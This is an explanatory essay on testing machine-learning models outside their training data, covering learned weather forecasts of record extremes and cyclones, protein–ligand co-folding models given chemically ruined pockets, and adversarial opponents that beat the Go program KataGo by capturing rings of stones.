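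Learned weather models may forecast some real extremes well because their training data includes similar events from other regions. This is possibly why GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well. A tester who looks only at Dubai's history would call that rain out-of-distribution, though it may not have been for the model.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same limit because they learn in a similar way, but repeating the test takes a lot of computing time. Each training run took about a week on four processors, so the 25 runs used about 700 processor-days.

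### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Comparing forecasts of broken records takes fewer resources because it uses existing models. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each grid point on land and each calendar month. They looked for values beyond those limits in 2018 and 2020. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, since one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points.

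Researchers compared GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physical model. Across all weather, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead.

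The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the old record. If the cap were strict, a record broken by 1°C would produce an error of at least 1°C, and one broken by 5°C, as in parts of north-western America in 2021, an error of at least 5°C. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records and grew much more slowly than the learned models' errors for heat and wind records.

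Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell favors a model that forecasts a record every day, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record, and HRES still had smaller errors. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) addresses the problem by adding marginal events to its heatwave tests. All of its learned models beat HRES on the marginal events, but none beat it on the lowest temperature during a heatwave. That temperature matters because people need cool nights to recover.

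### Does a mean forecast fail, or only look as if it does?

The three learned models are deterministic, meaning they give a single forecast, and were trained to minimise squared error. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39°C. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that such a forecast estimates an average of possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome, so comparing the two on extremes is unfair.

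A weather model can underpredict extremes without having any fault. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and a model always gives the best possible estimate of the mean, with a correlation of 0.9 between its forecasts and the actual temperatures. On days that turn out 5°C above normal, its forecasts will average 0.9² × 5, or about 4°C above normal. On days 10°C above normal, they will average 8.1°C, so the shortfall doubles when the extreme doubles. A run of a physics-based model whose forecasts vary as much as real temperatures, with a correlation of 0.88, would average 4.4°C and 8.8°C on the same days. It would look better on the extremes despite being less accurate overall.

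So errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken don't prove that a model can't extrapolate. Another of Zhang and colleagues' results is harder to explain by averaging. They varied the threshold a forecast had to reach to count as predicting a record, which should remove much of the effect of averaging. HRES still raised fewer false alarms than GraphCast when both caught the same share of records.

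Comparing ensembles is fairer. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, each of which describes one possible outcome. Wessel and colleagues compared how well ECMWF's physical ensemble and two probabilistic learned models from Google did at forecasting heat over land in 2022. The Google models were WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN).

| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Typical error on heat records |
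|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physical | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1°C |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9°C |

The ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the error is that of the ensemble's mean. A standard statistical correction removed most of the physical ensemble's misses, which means many of them came from a bias that forecasters can fix. But WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen still gave better probabilities for records than the corrected ensemble did. At three days, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble's, WeatherGen's was 21% better, and the corrected ensemble's was 14% better. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't).

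For record heat, this is strong evidence that the best learned systems have overtaken the physical ensemble. It doesn't settle the question for cold or wind, and it covers only one year. Wessel and colleagues also say their results don't rule out a problem with extrapolation. The models Zhang and colleagues tested belong to what Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University, calls an "older generation" in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026).

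### Two versions of what happened

Even when a record has been broken, the data used to check a forecast can be uncertain. Wessel and colleagues counted heat records in 2022 using two datasets that meteorologists commonly treat as true. ERA5 contained 622,799 records and ECMWF's operational estimate of current weather contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The operational estimate has finer detail, so it shows hot valleys that ERA5 smooths away.

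The choice of which dataset to treat as the truth affects which model scores best. Google fine-tuned both learned models on the operational estimate, and they clearly beat the physical ensemble when scored against it. Results against ERA5 were mixed, and the physical ensemble sometimes gave better probabilities for records. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the physical ensemble when scored against ERA5 but came last when scored against the operational estimate.

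Wessel and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither learned model had been trained on directly. Both models again beat the physical ensemble, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2 improved on it by 10% for records forecast three days ahead. About half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical one.

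### The newest results on cyclones

The newest evidence on tropical cyclones is also mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's on 178 storms. For the 2025 season, they could compare the tracks of 41 storms. FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did in about 90% of them, and GenCast did so in 78%. Both learned models underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

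Accurate track forecasts don't refute Sun and colleagues' objection, because large-scale winds steer a cyclone and those winds are usually ordinary. Even noTC forecast the tracks correctly. Learned models have had trouble when the path is rare. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather was better than physical models on typhoon tracks overall but worse on sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Results also vary between individual events. In a May 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues cited studies in which learned models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

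Hybrid systems try to correct the weak winds in forecasts with physics. *3DTCR* (2026) describes a model that learned from detailed physical simulations of western Pacific cyclones and adds the missing structure to FuXi's forecasts. The model also strengthened the forecast winds for two storms outside that region, Tropical Storm John in the eastern Pacific and Hurricane Milton in the North Atlantic, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding about storms of the same kind. Two storms are too few to show how reliable the model is.

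### One disturbance in a steady atmosphere

Testers can also give a model weather that could not occur on a real day. Hakim and Masanam (2023) did this with Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They wanted an atmosphere in which a single disturbance caused every change.

They started from x̄, the average weather of a season. The model would not leave this state alone, so they measured how much it changed in one step, N(x̄) − x̄, and subtracted that change from every later step:

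x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − (N(x̄) − x̄)

If x(t) is exactly x̄, the right-hand side reduces to x̄ and the weather never changes, so any change must come from the disturbance that the tester adds.

A local disturbance in the model did not immediately affect the whole globe. Hakim and Masanam had expected that it would, because nothing in training forces a signal to spread at a realistic speed.

- They lowered the pressure in one layer of air over the North Pacific but left the wind unchanged, a mismatch that physics does not allow to last. After an hour, air was flowing towards the low pressure at about 5 metres per second. After six hours, it had turned to circle the low, as the Earth's rotation requires.
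- They placed weak low-pressure areas in the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hPa deep did not strengthen, while deeper ones grew rapidly into hurricanes. This amounts to a boundary test, and meteorologists also think that real hurricanes need a seed of a certain strength.
- They repeated a hurricane run with all water vapour removed, and the storm died away. The network contains no equation for condensation, so it must have learned that hurricanes need moisture.

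Two further experiments, with steady heating in the tropics and a disturbance in the winter jet stream, also gave realistic results. The test oracle is textbook knowledge of how air responds, which is enough to reject a hurricane that grows without moisture but not to determine whether a hurricane's central pressure should be 950 or 960 hPa. Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physical model, and they call the agreement qualitative. The disturbances were also artificial rather than extreme. These results therefore don't conflict with noTC's failure, since a network can learn how moisture affects hurricanes and still underestimate the strongest ones.

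*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports stress tests of versions of AIFS, ECMWF's learned weather model, that were extended to waves, ocean and sea ice. In one test, ECMWF's researchers deleted all the sea ice from the starting state and slightly warmed the water where it had been. The ice grew back gradually, first in whichever hemisphere had winter, and its area recovered faster than its thickness, as in physical models. In another, they put long waves on an otherwise calm ocean. The waves crossed the ocean correctly, but the edge of the Antarctic ice ended up too far north, because that version had no sea-ice data and inferred the edge from the waves.

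A weather model can produce realistic maps even when its input is meaningless. Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, gave a newer version of FourCastNet random numbers instead of weather data. Within a few steps it produced smooth, coherent maps. The researchers count this as resilience, and it does help when measurements are noisy. The predicted track of Hurricane Florence stayed accurate with noise of up to 10% of each variable's normal spread. But a forecaster could not tell from such a map that the input was random.

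### Physical law as the test oracle

When an event has never happened, a tester can still check whether the parts of a forecast fit together. In a tropical cyclone, above the layer of air near the surface, the inward push of the pressure must balance the forces from the circling wind and the Earth's rotation:

g × slope = V²/r + fV

Here V is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number that depends on latitude. The slope is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the centre. For a wind of 50 metres per second 50 km from the centre, at 20 degrees north, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.0025. Dividing by g gives a slope of about 5.4 metres per kilometre. If a model forecasts that wind with a slope of only 2.7 metres per kilometre, its pressure map corresponds to a wind of about 35 metres per second. The tester can therefore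 tell without any observations that at least one of the two maps is wrong.

Sun and colleagues checked whether wind and pressure matched in FourCastNet's forecasts. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre they did not, and the mismatch was about as bad in the Full version, which forecast the storms fairly well, as in the noTC version, which did not. The check therefore revealed a real fault but could not identify which version would miss a Category 5 storm. Learned models do better over larger areas. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) found that three of them kept wind and pressure about as well balanced as ERA5 did after ERA5 was smoothed to the same level of detail.

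A different balance, between the pressure at any height and the weight of the air above it, gives earlier warning in very long runs. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) found that FourCastNet 3 drifts away from this balance before its runs break down, typically within a simulated year. Correcting the balance during the run can prevent the failure.

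Breaking a physical law does not always make a forecast worse. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow so quickly that they limit how far ahead anyone can forecast, a phenomenon called the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that learned models lack this rapid growth. They also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it was accurate for 6.5 days into the past, although small errors should make that practically impossible. The version of Pangu-Weather with one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere than the one with 24-hour steps, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think coarse training data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors spread. A test that required a butterfly effect would reject some of the best forecasting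 models available.

The remaining option is to generate the missing events with a physical model. Sun and colleagues suggest simulating hundreds of years of climate, training a learned model on a short stretch and comparing the extremes it produces with those in the rest of the simulation. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) generate single storms instead. They slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona until the simulated storm turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such a storm is a useful test case, but the "correct" forecast for it is itself a simulation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that a learned model that disagrees with a physical model is not necessarily wrong, since physical models have known errors too.

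When theory and simulation agree on the direction of the answer, they provide a check on a learned model. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) tested several learned climate models with the sea surface warmed by 2°C and 4°C. Theory and a physical climate model both predict that the air will warm by about as much as the sea, and by more over land. NeuralGCM, a hybrid with physical equations at its core, and DLESyM, a deep-learning model, came fairly close. Others missed the extra warming over land, and some showed the land cooling.

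## Protein structure models: inputs that break the chemistry

A model that predicts how a drug molecule sits in a protein may have learned the forces that hold the molecule there, or only where similar molecules sit in known structures. For ordinary proteins, both usually lead to the same answer. To find out which the model has learned, testers alter the protein so that it can no longer hold the molecule and check whether the prediction changes. The altered protein is unnatural, like the simulated hurricane from which researchers removed the moisture, but testers can predict from physics roughly what should happen.

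### From a sequence to coordinates

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, that folds into a particular shape. The 20 standard amino acids differ in their side chains, some of which carry an electric charge and some of which avoid water. Many proteins have a pocket, called a binding site, that holds a smaller molecule, or ligand. Several interactions can help the ligand bind. Opposite charges attract, hydrogen bonds form between suitable atoms, and parts that avoid water pack together. The ligand must also fit, because two atoms can't occupy the same space.

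Co-folding models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 take a protein's sequence and a chemical description of the ligand, and output the coordinates of both together. They also use the sequences, and often the known structures, of related proteins. Most are diffusion models that start from random atomic positions.

To score a prediction, the tester lays the predicted protein over the experimental one and measures how far each of the ligand's n atoms is from its true position. The error is the root mean square deviation (RMSD):

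RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. An RMSD below 2 Å usually counts as a success. If 24 of a ligand's 30 atoms are exactly right but the other six are each 5 Å off, the RMSD is 2.2 Å and the prediction fails.

On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 succeeded for about 81% of ligands, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. When given the pocket's location, it succeeded for 93%. AutoDock Vina, a docking program that tries many positions and scores them with approximate physics, reached about 60%. *AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that these success rates puzzled Markus Lill's group at the University of Basel, because developers had only about 100,000 structures of proteins with ligands for training.

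### Ruining the pocket

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. Their main example was the human enzyme CDK2 with ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged side chains help hold ATP's tail of three negatively charged phosphate groups. Masters et al. replaced, in three ways, all 11 amino acids whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of ATP.

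- Removal: they changed all 11 to glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom. This removes the side chains that held ATP and leaves an emptier pocket.
- Packing: they changed all 11 to phenylalanine, which has a bulky ring that avoids water. The rings fill the pocket and are poor company for a charged tail.
- Inversion: they changed each amino acid to a very dissimilar one. They measured dissimilarity as √((Δp/σₚ)² + (Δv/σᵥ)²), where Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume, and σₚ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of those differences. Small alanine became bulky tryptophan, for example, and positively charged lysine became glycine. The total charge of the 11 side chains went from zero to −3, which should repel ATP.

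They also altered ligands, replacing ATP's phosphates with one, two or three positively charged groups. In a different enzyme, they attached methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which adds bulk and prevents hydrogen bonds.

To check what should happen, they ran simulations that calculate the forces between atoms and move the ligand in and out of the pocket to estimate how often it would be bound.

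| Input | What the four models predicted | Bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unaltered | Correct site; errors from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold All-Atom) | 61% |
| Removal | Same binding position, with small changes | 42% |
| Packing | ATP fully inside the pocket in two models, shifted but still drawn to it in the others | 0% |
| Inversion | ATP in the original pocket, in much the same position | 0% |
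| ATP with positive groups | Little change at first; with three groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out | 0% |
| Glucose with added methyls | Chai-1 moved it out after one; AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually; Boltz-1 slowest | 81% with one, 6% with two, 0% with three or more |

Several predictions for the packed and inverted pockets had atoms overlapping, which is wrong whatever the ligand ought to do.

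Masters and colleagues then gave AlphaFold 3 the three kinds of altered pocket for 285 protein–ligand complexes. After each kind of alteration, more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly in the unaltered proteins stayed within 2 Å of their original position. The altered side chains therefore affect the models' predictions, but much less than the chemistry requires.

### Recall or chemistry

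If a model had learned only where ATP sits in proteins like CDK2, changing 11 of nearly 300 amino acids would make little difference to its prediction, because the protein would still be recognisable. A model that had learned the forces between ATP and the protein should change its prediction when those forces change. The results for the packed and inverted pockets are therefore good evidence of recall.

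The mechanism Masters and colleagues suggest is that the search for related proteins probably returns the same results after the alteration, so much of the model's input is unchanged. This can't easily explain every case. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that AlphaFold 3 depends heavily on diverse related sequences, while Chai-1 and Boltz-1 do not, yet all three kept ATP in the inverted pocket.

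CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the Basel group repeated the pocket test on a complex that was not, the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor. Three models kept the inhibitor in nearly the same position after every alteration, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom was wrong even before the alterations. However, the MEK1 complex scored 46 out of 100 for similarity to its nearest training example, and even complexes scoring 30 to 40 typically have a closely related protein and pocket in the training data. The test therefore shows that recall extends to new ligands in familiar pockets, but it does not show how the models treat an unfamiliar protein.

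*Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust* (2021), an earlier adversarial study, found the opposite weakness. An algorithm searched for small changes that would mislead RoseTTAFold, and changing only five amino acids produced a very different predicted structure. The two results are compatible because an optimised search looks for the few changes to which a model is too sensitive, whereas the Basel group chose changes by their chemistry, without using the models.

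### Is it fair to test an impossible complex?

Some alterations are better tests than others. In the simulations, ATP still spent 42% of the time bound after removal, compared with 61% in the unaltered protein, because it keeps several contacts with the backbone and nothing blocks its way in. A model that leaves ATP there may be right, so counting this as a failure could mean rejecting a correct prediction. The glucose test has a similar problem. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with responding as expected to the first methyl group, but in their simulation glucose with one methyl was still bound 81% of the time. The three models that barely moved the glucose were closer to that result.

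Co-folding models also cannot output "this does not bind". They have to put the ligand somewhere, even when no position is correct. Their training structures show ligands that did bind, so they have learned to predict where a ligand would bind, assuming that it does. The old pocket may therefore be a sensible guess if it has been emptied, but not if it is full of phenylalanine, since the models could have put ATP elsewhere on the surface.

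Recall may also work well for natural proteins. Evolution tends to preserve a pocket that a cell needs, so a protein that resembles CDK2 will usually bind ATP in the same place. Relying on recall is more dangerous when someone is designing a new protein or wants to know the effect of a change, such as a mutation that makes a tumour resistant to a drug.

Real mutations partly support this concern. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with measured structural changes and found that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, a newer version of Boltz-1, had limited accuracy, particularly for mutations that strongly disturb the structure. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered 15 proteins known to switch between two folds, targeting the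 places where experiments had shown that mutations cause the switch. AlphaFold 3's predictions mostly stayed close to the original fold until 40% of the amino acids had been changed.

### Confidence when nothing binds

The models must output a structure, so a low confidence score is the only warning they can produce. They estimate their accuracy for each atom on a scale of 0 to 100, and users generally treat scores above 70 as high.

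These scores were of little use as a warning in the pocket tests. Among complexes scoring above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of ligands within 2 Å of the experimental position when the pocket was intact, and still placed 42% to 52% there when the pocket was ruined. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026), which discusses such tests, reports that mutations reversing the charges around ATP did not substantially reduce confidence.

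Feldman and colleagues mutated 200 proteins to measure how confidence falls as damage increases, choosing replacements to be as disruptive as possible. AlphaFold 3's average ranking score was 0.73 with 5% of the amino acids changed and 0.62 with 20% changed. It fell below 0.6, a common threshold for high confidence, only at 40%. Deleting amino acids had a larger effect, and the average fell to 0.48 with 10% deleted.

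ESMFold, which predicts structures without using related sequences, changed its predictions much more between 20% and 40% mutation. That doesn't show it is more accurate, because nobody knows what shape these proteins would take, if any. Natural proteins can also share a fold when most of their amino acids differ, although evolution has selected those differences, while Feldman and colleagues chose mutations to damage the protein.

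A more realistic test uses molecules that chemists expected to bind but that did not. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* covers about 2,340 molecules that earlier teams picked by docking and then tested in the laboratory against three proteins, finding 653 active. The table shows each method's AUROC for telling active molecules from inactive ones, where guessing gives 50%.

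| Target | AlphaFold 3's confidence | Boltz-2's predicted binding strength | Docking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 receptor | 56% | 84% | 79% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 46% | about 71% | about 71% |
| AmpC, a bacterial enzyme | 61% | 68% | 77% |

AlphaFold 3's confidence was close to useless for deciding whether these molecules bind. Developers trained it to estimate the accuracy of a position, not whether a molecule binds. Boltz-2 has a separate output for binding strength and did much better, although *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found that its success varied with how closely the active molecules resembled its training data. The comparison with docking is also not quite fair, because researchers had used docking to select the molecules.

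### Real complexes, near and far from the training data

The strongest support for the recall explanation comes from real complexes. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. They scored how closely each complex's pocket, and the ligand's shape and position in it, resembled the nearest training example. All four models did worse as similarity fell. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters describes the decline as almost linear.

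To check whether unfamiliar complexes were physically harder, Škrinjar and colleagues docked ligands back into their own experimental structures. This worked about equally well at all levels of similarity to the training data, so the unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder. They also copied the ligand's position from the nearest training structure and adjusted it slightly. For familiar complexes, this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3 when they judged only the ligand's position. AlphaFold 3 scored 81% on a benchmark in which 87% of the complexes were more than 50% similar to a training example.

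The models also tend to place ligands in familiar pockets in real proteins. Walters describes a study of 16 proteins that have both a main pocket and a second one elsewhere, called an allosteric site. The study found that models often put allosteric ligands in the main pocket. When Walters repeated it with Boltz-1, the model placed most main-pocket ligands correctly but was usually more than 10 Å off for the allosteric ones. All of the structures were probably in the training data, but most known structures of these proteins have a ligand in the main pocket. *Fine-Tuning DiffDock‑L for Allosteric Kinase Docking* also found that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 did worse on allosteric ligands, even when they predicted the protein accurately.

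The most favourable evidence for co-folding comes from Mac1, a coronavirus protein. The study that examined the three lists of docked molecules also compared predictions with 489 unpublished Mac1 structures with different ligands. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed roughly 70% of the ligands within 2 Å, while Boltz-2 placed 53% and a docking program placed 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy did not depend on how closely the ligand resembled one in the training data.

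This result does not necessarily contradict Škrinjar and colleagues, because the training data already contained many structures of Mac1, and the Mac1 study compared only the ligands' chemical structures, not their positions in the pocket. A chemist improving a known drug candidate for a well-studied protein can therefore expect useful predictions, but there is much less reason to trust a prediction for a new kind of binding.

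### Adding physics

Developers can correct some errors without retraining. Boltz-1x applies simple physical rules while the model generates a structure, pushing overlapping atoms apart and keeping the ligand from turning into its mirror image. Škrinjar and colleagues found that this fixed most such errors, but accuracy still fell just as much on unfamiliar complexes. A tester who checked only for overlapping atoms would have passed a model that still relied on recalling its training data.

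The design of the network may be part of the problem. *Boltz-1 as a force field* reports that Boltz-1 learned the energies of molecules poorly, and that it did significantly better after a change to how it represents the distances between atoms. Another approach is to change the training data. In *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, Walters describes PEARL, a commercial model whose developers added synthetic data generated with physics.

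Even a newer model that relies on recall may have learned some physics. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) used a sampling method to find structures that Boltz-2 rarely produces and calculate their probabilities. For EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that opens and closes, Boltz-2 produced a half-open form absent from its training data. This form was also stable in one of two physics-based energy calculations.

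The probabilities were much less realistic. Experiments indicate that chignolin, a tiny protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time, but Boltz-2 gave it only a 0.0025% chance of leaving its folded state. When a model is this biased towards one structure, ruining a pocket could change its probabilities without changing its top prediction. Hasyim proposes using the method to test how the probabilities change when a pocket mutates, which would detect such a change.

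## Go programs: an opponent trained to find losing positions

The strongest Go programs beat every human player, yet some lose to a program that a human beginner can beat. Researchers discovered this by training that program solely to beat them. Unlike the testers of protein models, who chose their alterations from known chemistry, these researchers did not know beforehand what kind of failure they would find.

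In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. The rules determine the winner of any finished game, so they are a complete test oracle.

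In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best players in the world, by four games to one (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). KataGo, an open-source program that many players use for practice and analysis, works similarly. A neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a tree search uses those estimates to look ahead. The number of search steps, called visits, measures how much computation KataGo uses to choose a move.

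Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they put its Elo rating about 650 points above that of the world's top player. By the Elo formula, that player would win about 2% of games against it.

### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy, meaning a strategy for making one particular system perform badly.

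1. The opponent starts with random weights, so it would lose every game against a strong program. It therefore begins against an early, weak version of KataGo that uses no search.
2. To choose a move, the opponent runs its own tree search. At KataGo's turns in that search, it uses KataGo's network to predict the reply.
3. The opponent learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
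4. When it wins more than half its games (later, three-quarters), the testers switch to a stronger version of KataGo or give KataGo more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The testers must be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they do not need to read its weights. The opponent can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game. Two human players would probably have agreed that KataGo had won, but it lost under the rules the testers had set, which had been included in its training.

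Wang and colleagues easily fixed this fault by stopping KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the opponent then lost every game. Against the repaired program, they trained a new opponent, which found a much deeper fault.

### Capturing a ring of stones

The new opponent first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred or so moves, the opponent surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere and builds a huge lead. The opponent then captures the whole ring, which is enough to win the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

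| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search reduces KataGo's mistakes but does not eliminate them, and it is slow. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues examined ten lost games at the last point where KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits it chose a wrong move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But an opponent trained against more search set its traps further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

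These losses are not false rejections, because KataGo could easily have saved the positions. It could usually have captured the small group inside the ring, and Wang and colleagues think that a player with only a few months' experience might have found the right move.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once and so greatly overestimates them. Information passes from stone to stone through the network's layers, and on a ring it may return to where it started without the network detecting this. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. They broke a ring by changing the colour of a single stone, which affected neither the best move nor which groups would survive, yet KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Testers probe image classifiers in a similar way, using pairs of nearly identical digits to find cases where the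 program's answer changes although the right answer does not.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

The trained opponent is very bad at Go, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it, and professionals would beat it easily.

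A rating can't describe this, because it gives each player a single number, which works only if whoever beats a strong player will usually beat a weak one. The same assumption failed for the driving software that got through a narrow gap and crashed in a wider one. KataGo's rating is a good measure of its average strength against the opponents it normally meets. Its worst-case strength is its result against the opponent that suits it least. The table gives only an upper limit on that strength, since a better-trained opponent might beat KataGo more often.

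The circular pattern of wins also helps to show that KataGo's losses came from a specific fault. If the opponent had simply become a stronger player, its wins would not have exposed any particular weakness.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the opponent's games and then played without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

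### Why self-play missed it

KataGo had played about 57 million games against itself, and the trained opponent needed only about one million to find the weakness. (Those games used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, because KataGo searched so much in the later ones.)

The most likely reason is that both sides in self-play make the same mistake. To win by capturing a ring, a player has to give up most of the board to attack a group that its own network rates as safe. The search usually rejects such a plan after a few moves. If a ring forms by accident, neither side is likely to attack it, so the result of the game rarely corrects the error. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently did not reach one.

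An ordinary test that sampled games between good players would also have included few rings, because rings are very uncommon in normal games. KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did.

Testing with strange opponents would not have been enough either. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that played at random, stayed near the edge, filled the board in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. None of them did well once KataGo used even four visits per move, although their games were about as far from normal Go as the trained opponent's games.

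### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second defence, they trained KataGo and its opponent in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to beat each new attack before the opponent looked for another. For the third, they built a new Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo and most other strong programs instead use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points.

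The table shows how often a newly trained opponent beat each defended program.

| Defended program | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

All of these opponents won by capturing rings. The two rows for KataGo's own versions don't show that KataGo got worse, because each opponent had different training. The second row's opponent also did better against the December version than the first row's opponent did.

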